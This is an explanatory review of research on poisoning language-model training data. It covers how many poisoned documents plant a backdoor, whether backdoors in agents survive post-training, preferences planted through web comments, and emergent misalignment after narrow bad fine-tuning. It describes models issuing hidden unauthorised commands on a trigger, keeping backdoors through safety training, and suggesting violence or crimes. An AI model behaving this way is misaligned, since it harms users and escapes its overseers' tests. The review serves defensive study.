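Wikipedia matters more for language models. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the whole site, which Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A false edit stays in the copy if it is live when the article is copied, even if editors soon correct the page. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way. They calculate that this would be up to 0.27 per cent of the pretraining data for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their data.

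Carlini and colleagues checked two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. They recommend that each dataset include a digital fingerprint of every file, so that users can tell if the content has changed. Six of the datasets they studied have adopted the fingerprints, but these don't help if a page was already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers listed it. For Wikipedia, they suggest copying articles in random order or allowing time for corrections.

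### How a backdoor forms

Suppose some English documents contain a rare phrase and continue in German after it. At first, the model might give the first German word a probability of 0.001, which is a loss of 6.9. Making German more likely everywhere would lower that loss but also raise the loss on ordinary English documents, so later training steps would reverse the change. Making German more likely only after the phrase doesn't raise the loss on ordinary documents, because they don't contain the phrase. Later steps therefore leave this part of each adjustment in place, and repeated steps strengthen it until the model reliably switches to German after the phrase.

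Clean data helps hide a backdoor by keeping the planted behaviour from appearing without the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same effect in a fine-tuned agent, a model that operates software tools. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after a trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones.

This account also gives a reason to doubt that clean data dilutes a backdoor, since documents without the trigger contain no information about what should follow it. But the model uses the same weights for everything it does, so a lot of clean training might still weaken the link between the trigger and the response. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

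### A share of the data, or a number of documents?

Zhang and colleagues followed the older assumption and let their attacker control a fixed share of the training tokens, 0.1 per cent. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private contents of its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and biased the model towards a certain product or a false fact. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. They also lowered the share in tenfold steps for the gibberish attack and found that 0.001 per cent was enough.

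All of these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and the share of poisoned tokens always rose and fell together, and 0.001 per cent was a million tokens for every model. Predictions based on the number and the share differ only when the size of the dataset changes. On the three trillion tokens of Dolma, 0.001 per cent would be 30 million tokens, while a fixed number would still be one million.

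Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share by keeping the number fixed while the clean data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal after an earlier model, makes good use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of these versions three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

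The poisoned documents were again meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text was visibly worse. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

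The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is a small share of each dataset, as the table shows.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Training tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
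| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The smallest model had 22 times the share of poisoned documents that the largest had, yet 250 documents affected it least, which is evidence against the share being decisive. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with around 400 or more for the other three, according to Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the research. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

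Testing three amounts of poison is not enough to prove that the required number of poisoned documents is exactly constant. The number lies between 100 and 250 for each model, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew 22-fold. But the timing suggests that it did not rise, because the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest model after about 150 to 250.

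It is less clear whether to count documents or tokens. The two studies of the gibberish attack agree quite well if we count tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a million poisoned tokens worked and 100,000 did not clearly work, while Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000. But Zhang and colleagues' documents were several times shorter, so their threshold would be much higher if counted in documents. They also tested their models after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested theirs during and after pretraining.

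### Separate training steps

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also used poisoned data to make models switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an existing model, from a version saved halfway through its pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, even when one had been trained on far more clean text than another.

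The way the poisoned examples were spread across training batches did make some difference. A training program changes the weights once per batch, using the average of the adjustments computed from the examples in it. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each affected batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce only one such step. Spread over a hundred batches, they produce a hundred steps, each of which can reduce the error left by the one before.

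This idea fits an experiment in which researchers trained versions of Pythia from three points in its pretraining on batches that contained only poisoned examples. All three versions learned the switch after four batches, although one had already seen four times as much clean text as another. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so each version saw about 4,100 poisoned examples in only four training steps. A real attacker's documents would probably be so rare that no batch contained more than one. The number of poisoned documents would then equal the number of poisoned steps, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

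### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, switch to German in more than 80 per cent of test cases, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09 per cent of the largest.

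For Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

In this formula, n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives β as about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000, so a hundred times as much data requires only about an eighth more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for larger datasets.

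In the Llama experiment, the researchers also paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and was refused. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned in every dataset. Adding harmless examples didn't weaken the backdoor, but the researchers didn't test what would happen if refusals outnumbered poisoned examples by a hundred to one.

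In *SilentCall*, a large share of poisoned examples couldn't make up for a small number. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, a model with 4 billion parameters never learned the backdoor, a hidden use of a tool, from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. This backdoor also needed many times more poisoned examples than the switch to German, so no single figure applies to all behaviours.

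The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for the language switch fell from 90 to 20.

### How far the fixed number extends

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models can be much larger. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues note that their 100 billion tokens were about 5 per cent of a full OLMo run. This implies that a full run uses some 2 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, or almost 300 per parameter. In that much data, 250 poisoned documents would be about 8 billion tokens apart on average, eight times as far apart as in Souly and colleagues' largest run.

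Those gaps could matter because backdoors fade during further training on clean text. In the Pythia models, how quickly they faded depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the earlier training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Clean text changes weights that the backdoor depends on, even though it doesn't contradict the backdoor. If the poisoned documents are far enough apart, the model might forget more between two of them than it learns from each. This did not happen at intervals of a billion tokens, and nobody in these studies tested longer ones.

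More complex behaviours may need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. After post-training, the success rate was only about 20 per cent, even with 32 attempts per test case.

Anthropic also doubts that the finding helps attackers much, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. This would work if the number of poisoned tokens determines the attack's success. If the number of separate training steps containing poisoned text determines it, the benefit of a longer page would depend on whether the training program splits the page across several batches.

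### Damage to ordinary text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison harms a model's predictions of clean text that contains no trigger. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text, with poisoned chats in which a trigger leads to gibberish or to French. Because they were interested in general damage, they used higher poison rates than studies of backdoors do. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training. If ε is the poison rate, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

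(perplexity with poison / perplexity without) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows. Ten times as much poison does 10 times the damage if a is 1, about 32 times if a is 1.5, and 100 times if a is 2.

A simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Take a model with a single weight θ, and set θ = 0 where the loss on clean text is lowest. Near that point the clean loss rises like the bottom of a bowl, by ½hθ², where h measures how steeply the sides curve. Suppose that the poison's loss falls by gθ as θ increases, so the poison pulls the weight to one side. Training minimises the average over both kinds of text:

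(1 − ε) × ½hθ² − ε × gθ

The minimum is at θ = εg / ((1 − ε)h), or about εg/h when ε is small. The weight therefore moves in proportion to the poison rate. Putting this value into ½hθ² gives the damage to the clean loss:

damage ≈ ε²g² / (2h)

Doubling the poison moves the weight twice as far and quadruples the rise in loss. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a small relative rise in perplexity is about equal to the rise in loss and also roughly quadruples. Halder and colleagues prove the general version for any number of weights, if the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction.

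The measured exponents did not follow this rule. They were not whole numbers, and they changed with training time and model size. The exponent started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. By the end of training, C and the exponent a were both higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means less when ε is below 1. Larger models might therefore be damaged more than smaller ones at high poison rates and less at low ones.

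A start near 1 is easy to explain. Developers stop training before a model reaches the bottom of the bowl, and on a slope the damage is proportional to the distance moved. For exponents between 1 and 2, Halder and colleagues propose that the bowl is almost flat in many directions. In the formula for one weight, a small h makes the damage very large, because little holds the weight in place. Training is slow in such directions, so the model learns neither the clean text nor the poison fully there. Suppose that after training time T, the distance still to go on clean text shrinks as T^(−β), while the poison's pull grows as ε × T^γ. The two are equal when T = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and both then equal ε^(β/(β+γ)). Since damage grows with the square of distance, the exponent is

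a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β is three times γ, the exponent is 1.5. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model did show many nearly flat directions. But the explanation also assumes that training happens to stop around when the two effects balance. The researchers say the link to real language models still needs to be established.

A fractional exponent can also arise more simply, from a mixture of the two ordinary cases. If the damage at poison rate ε is ε + 10ε², it is 0.075 at a rate of 5 per cent and 0.6 at 20 per cent. Quadrupling the poison rate therefore multiplies the damage by eight, as it would with an exponent of 1.5. Over a limited range of poison rates, the mixture is hard to tell from a true power law.

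### Which share counts

The two findings are compatible because they concern different harms. Souly and colleagues measured what a model writes after a trigger, while Halder and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text without a trigger and state that they did not measure whether a backdoor works. A poison rate of 0.00016 per cent is about 6,000 times lower than 1 per cent. Under the power law, the damage to the model's predictions on clean text would be about 6,000 times smaller if the exponent is 1, and almost 40 million times smaller if it is 2. The law may not hold at such low rates, but the prediction agrees with the finding that backdoored models behave normally without the trigger.

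In Halder and colleagues' experiments, each model had a fixed amount of training, so doubling the poison rate also doubled the number of poisoned tokens. The experiments alone therefore don't show that the share, rather than the number, causes the damage. The case for the share comes from the theory. Training minimises an average loss, which weights the poison by its share of the data, and on ordinary text the clean documents oppose its effect.

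Halder and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which each training example provides information about only one feature. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, they outweigh the poison, but if a feature has only a few, one poisoned example can determine what the model learns about it. A trigger is the extreme case because it is a feature with no clean examples.

The share may matter for backdoors too, if we count only the documents relevant to the behaviour. All the documents that contain the trigger are poisoned, so that share is 100 per cent however much other text is in the training data. The number of poisoned documents then determines whether the model gets enough training steps to learn the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

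A false claim planted without a trigger competes with true ones in the training data. Suppose that a tenth of the documents that name the author of *The Origin of Species* name Wallace. The model minimises its average loss by giving Wallace a probability of 0.1, and every additional correct document lowers that probability. By this reasoning, an attacker needs a certain share of the documents on a subject rather than a fixed number, so a well-covered subject should be harder to poison than an obscure one. Zhang and colleagues planted false facts, but only at a rate of 0.1 per cent and with the same amount of data for every model, so their results can't show whether the number or the share matters. Souly and colleagues tested only behaviours with a trigger.

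## Does a backdoor survive later training, and do larger models resist it?

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so anything an outsider plants at that stage matters only if it survives post-training, where developers choose the data more carefully.

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws whenever a trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. The backdoors stayed active, and Souly and colleagues note that they were more likely to persist in larger models. Part of the safety training was reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*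 that one of the models inserted flaws slightly more often afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of improved ability.

Zhang and colleagues, whose pretraining attacks are described in the previous section, note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. It is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. Their own pretraining backdoor for harmful requests did not make models measurably less safe after post-training, but the trigger still changed the replies, which often became incoherent. They suspect their briefly trained models were not capable enough to learn the behaviour properly.

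### Clean training after a fine-tuned backdoor

Zhan and colleagues (not the Zhang team) studied the case of a company that builds on a model someone else supplied. They fine-tuned three models to issue an unauthorised command when a trigger appeared. Then, as an unsuspecting company might, they trained the models on clean software engineering tasks, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

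Before the clean training, the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. After training on the worked examples, it worked in 8 cases for the model with 3 billion parameters, 20 for the one with 7 billion and 7 for the one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the counts were almost the same, at 7, 20 and 8. These results show no trend with size, but the comparison is imperfect because the largest model has a newer design that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

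Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact because it trains the model on its own outputs. The clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the model didn't issue the command and there was nothing to penalise. Training on the worked examples, which also lacked the trigger, probably changed the weights more because it pushed the model towards thousands of texts it had not written. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or different training would remove the backdoor completely.

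### A backdoor from pretraining in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests the whole process, from poisoned web text to a finished agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. The planted behaviour was again an unauthorised command. They then gave every model the same clean post-training in three stages: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

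They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare cue that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The other was a natural cue, a type of text that some users' requests would contain anyway. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command in a single try, and how often they issued it at least once in 32 tries at the same request.

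| Model | Natural cue, 32 tries | Natural cue, one try | Rare cue, 32 tries | Rare cue, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed a lot. With the natural cue and 32 tries, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent and the 4-billion ones from 87.9 to 96.7. With the rare cue, the best 1.7-billion run reached 9.4 per cent and the worst 4-billion run only 3.8, so the evidence for a size effect is much weaker there. (The success rate of about 20 per cent in the previous section came from the best of the three 4-billion runs with the rare cue.)

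The natural cue worked about as well in forms that were absent from the poisoned documents as in forms that appeared there, so the models had learned a general pattern. But the gap between the two cues may come partly from the requests that contained them. The requests with the natural cue asked for help setting up software, where a command of this kind might fit in. The requests with the rare cue were for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that asked for a download or an installation.

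These results also come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the largest models reached 3.2 per cent over 32 tries with the natural cue and 0.0 per cent with the rare one. A backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training, but whether it does depends on more than the amount of poison.

### What 32 tries measure

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

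1 − (1 − p)³²

An agent that acted on the cue in only about 8 per cent of tries could still succeed at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of requests. The measured single-try rate was much higher, at 50.9 per cent. If every request had that chance, 32 tries would almost never all fail, yet about 7 per cent of requests produced no success. The backdoor must therefore work very often on some requests and hardly ever on others.

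The rare cue shows this more clearly. If every request had a 1.8 per cent chance of success on each try, 44 per cent would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5 per cent, and most of the successes came from a small group of requests.

The researchers chose 32 tries because an agent in use would meet the cue many times and an attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but the test repeated the same request, while different users make different requests. Over 32 randomly chosen requests with the rare cue, the chance of at least one success would be about 44 per cent, so the published figure understates the risk in that situation. The single-try figure applies to one user making one request.

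Success grows with model size on both measures. From the smallest model to the largest, the success rate with the natural cue rises about sevenfold over 32 tries and about seventyfold in a single try.

### Preferences planted through public comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning that needs no trigger. They asked whether someone could make a model favour one company over its competitor by posting comments on many ordinary websites.

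The researchers first estimated how many such comments would reach the training data. Of 181,857 crawled web pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. The researchers inserted comments into copies of such pages. The text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13 per cent of all pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the same collection of training data.

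The estimate is probably high for a casual attacker. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, which would lower the estimate to about 0.03 per cent. They also didn't post anything on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments moderators would delete.

Next they trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained poisoned comparisons between two carmakers, two aircraft manufacturers or two vaccine makers. They tested each model on 20 new comparisons per pair, checking whether it gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's choice or to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models preferred the attacker's choice a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent added to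 that share, before and after fine-tuning on clean chats and safety examples.

| Model | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 10 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

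All five models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones kept less of it. The last two rows differ by 1.7 points, which is one comparison out of 60, so their order means little. At the lowest poison rate, 0.001 per cent, the remaining shift was between 1.5 and 4.2 points and did not fall steadily with model size.

Some kinds of poison are also more likely than others to reach training. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on each kind of poisoned document, the planted preference survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, the trigger for a harmful-request backdoor in 6.7 per cent, and random gibberish in 1.2 per cent. Rewriting might therefore stop many backdoors that depend on a rare trigger but let most propaganda through. Graf and colleagues didn't test a natural trigger,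 which rewriting may be less likely to remove.

### The same amount of poison in both studies

In the agent study, the planted command became more frequent in larger models, while in Graf and colleagues' study the planted preference became weaker. The agent study used the same amount of poison for every model, with 0.1 per cent equal to 100 million tokens. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate their largest model saw 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet kept less of the preference. The amount of poison therefore can't explain the opposite trends, and adjusting for it makes the contrast larger.

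Some of their runs allow a fairer comparison, because a large model at a low poison rate was trained on about as many poisoned tokens as a small model at a high one.

| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
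| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |

Within each pair, the shift before fine-tuning is similar even though the poison rates differ tenfold. The experiments in the previous section couldn't settle whether the number or the share of poisoned tokens matters for a claim without a trigger, but here the number predicts the result better. This may be because ordinary web text seldom compares these companies directly, so clean documents do little to counteract the poisoned ones. After fine-tuning, the larger model kept less of the shift in both pairs.

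In the agent study, the size trend is harder to see with smaller amounts of poison. With the rare cue and 50,000 poisoned documents, or about 10 million tokens, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6 per cent in the smallest model, 20.8 per cent in the middle one and 0.8 per cent in the largest. These were single runs, so chance may account for much of the difference. The larger models were also trained on more clean text.

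The agents never issued the command after training with 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. These documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so it would take about 2,100 of them to match the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish attack. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4 per cent. The agent study measured success after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before, so the command may be harder to learn than gibberish, easier to lose in post-training, or both.

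### Why the trends might differ

A trigger could explain the opposite trends, because clean post-training data doesn't contradict a backdoor but may well contain balanced comparisons that weaken a general preference. If so, larger models should generally keep backdoors better and preferences worse. Zhang and colleagues planted both kinds of behaviour in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training. Larger models were more likely to repeat their private prompts when the trigger appeared, but the backdoor that made models produce gibberish and the planted preferences showed no clear pattern with size. Zhan and colleagues also found that the backdoors they fine-tuned into their models survived no better in the largest one, so a trigger alone doesn't seem to determine the trend.

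More likely, the agent study measured learning as well as survival. Before post-training, the models hardly knew the chat format used in the tests, so even a well-learned backdoor might not have shown up. With the natural cue, the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter models over 32 tries rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training. We therefore can't calculate what share of the backdoor survived, although we can for the preferences. The larger models may just have learned the backdoor better. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) gives some support for this. It reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster.

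Across the last two stages of post-training, the backdoor's success over 32 tries with the natural cue went from 14.2 to 13.1 per cent in the smallest models, from 55.9 to 51.9 per cent in the middle-sized ones and from 92.0 to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Nearly all of the difference between sizes was already present after the first stage.

The content of that first stage may also matter. In the agent study, half of the main set of worked examples taught the models to write commands, which the planted behaviour requires. Graf and colleagues used chats and safety examples, which have no such connection to carmakers. They also posed each comparison in the poison's format before fine-tuning but in the new chats' format afterwards, so some of the lost preference may still be in the model but tied to the old format. Asking the fine-tuned models in the old format would test this.

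The two studies also differ in how often they repeated the poisoned examples. Graf and colleagues used only 40 for each pair of companies, while the agent study used about half a million different documents. If an example is about 50 tokens long, then at the highest poison rate Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on each one about 26,000 times, and their smallest about 1,300 times. The larger models may have memorised the examples without forming a broad preference.

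Finally, the two studies cover different sizes and overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Persistence could fall with size up to about a billion parameters and then rise, although Zhang and colleagues saw no such reversal. *Sleeper Agents* gives the most direct support among these studies for the claim that backdoors survive better in larger models. Zhan and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning but did not find that larger models retained them better. None of these results is a good basis for predicting what happens in a commercial model many times larger.

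### What ordinary tests can find

In the agent study, ability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five common benchmarks, against 58.3 for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right command on 67.2 per cent of a set of command-line tasks, against 64.6 for the clean model. The poisoned models never issued the unauthorised command on those tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of tries on versions of the trigger tests without the rare cue.

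A tester who happened to include the natural cue would have a much better chance of seeing the command. At the average rate for the largest models, ten different requests with that cue would almost certainly produce the command at least once, provided someone checked the output for it. Even a tester who knew the rare cue and put it in ten requests would have only about a one in six chance of seeing the command.

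A crudely planted backdoor can lower a model's scores on ability tests. When Zhan and colleagues added a backdoor to the 30-billion-parameter model, the number of software problems it solved fell from 101 out of 300 to 20, and later clean training did not restore it. A company would notice the fall only if it could compare the model with the original, and even then it could not identify the cause from the score alone. The two smaller models' scores rose from zero to a few per cent, probably because the data that carried the backdoor also contained normal examples of the work.

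Planted preferences are easier to test for because the tester doesn't have to guess a secret cue. Anyone can ask the model to compare two carmakers, but common benchmarks don't include such questions, and a single answer in favour of one company proves little. Graf and colleagues could identify the shift because they had trained a clean model of the same size for comparison. A company that buys a finished model usually doesn't have a clean version.

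## Narrow bad training data with broad effects

In the poisoning experiments so far, the poisoned examples showed the behaviour the researchers later tested for. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can also make a model behave badly on subjects absent from the examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned in this sense if its answers conflict with human values, and researchers usually use an LLM judge to check whether they do.

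### Insecure code and the security-course control

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GPT-4o suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

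A control experiment used almost the same data but presented the flawed code as material for a security course. When the model was fine-tuned on this version instead, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the effect depends on both the code and the reason the conversation implies for writing it.

This control has been hard to repeat on smaller open models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both versions, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the course material. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. Insecure code has too little effect on these models for the control to show a clear reduction. Much of the later research therefore uses bad medical, financial or career advice, which has a stronger effect.

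### Harmful answers to harmless questions

A model that has lost its refusals helps a user who asks for something harmful. A model with emergent misalignment can suggest something dangerous even when the user only says that they are bored. A missing refusal can't explain that suggestion, because the user made no harmful request.

Domingues and colleagues also exclude cases where a model trained on bad medical advice gives more of it, because the model has only learned its task. They exclude harmful answers that a model gives because fine-tuning damaged its knowledge, since these reflect a loss of ability.

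Harmless training data can also cause some misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Harmless toilet-themed data gave 4.5 per cent. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that harmful content caused the change, unless the experimenter also trains a model on comparable harmless data. Nadaf made this comparison using a mixture of four subjects, and the bad version led to 26.9 per cent misaligned answers while the harmless one led to 1.0 per cent. Bad content therefore clearly matters when the effect is strong.

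### A reckless author or a side effect of training

Nadaf gives two explanations. The first is that pretraining teaches a model that an author's traits go together, so someone reckless about medicine is probably reckless about money too. Fine-tuning on reckless answers then strengthens the model's representation of a reckless author, which affects its answers on every subject. The security-course label would prevent this, since a responsible teacher might write the same code. The second explanation is that fine-tuning changes many weights to fit the narrow data, and some of those weights happen to affect unrelated answers.

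If the first explanation is right, the representation should exist before fine-tuning. To look for it, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answer twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the activations came from it. Nadaf then extracted the few directions that captured most of this difference. The directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random directions.

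Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations. For a single direction u of length 1, the removal turns the activations h into

h′ = h − (u · h)u

If the activation vector h is (3, 4) and the direction u is (1, 0), removing the part of h that lies along u leaves (0, 4), and the model can still use what remains. Removing the directions reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to 0.0, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate from 0.0 to 45.4 per cent as the added amount grew. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

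This shows that the directions can produce misalignment, but it is weaker evidence that they spread misalignment from one subject to another. Removing them during fine-tuning also cut the share of bad advice on the training topic from 90.2 per cent to zero, so the model had learned no bad behaviour to generalise. When Nadaf instead removed the directions only while the fine-tuned model was answering, about a third of the misalignment went away, so the rest may reach the answers by other routes.

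Another of Nadaf's measurements partly supports the second explanation. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the same code labelled as course material did. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push the two shared, and ordinary harmless chat pushed harder than either. Most of the early push therefore has nothing to do with the implied author.

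### Closeness to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against explaining emergent misalignment by a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 prompts were from the fine-tuning data, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm. Prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

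That correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging removes most of the noise. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce it, and distance would explain only about 5 per cent of the variation from prompt to prompt. For the three datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

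The format of the data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. They also found that models trained on medical and on financial advice shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction), while a model trained on insecure code shifted in a different direction (−0.04 with the medical model). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between three fine-tuned models, which agrees with these results because all three were trained on advice.

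To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues instructed unmodified models to act evil and found no consistent link between harm and distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one of the four models it was almost the same as with fine-tuning. The comparison also rules out less than they claim, because an instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, whereas a persona learned from medical advice might well come out more strongly on questions that resemble that advice.

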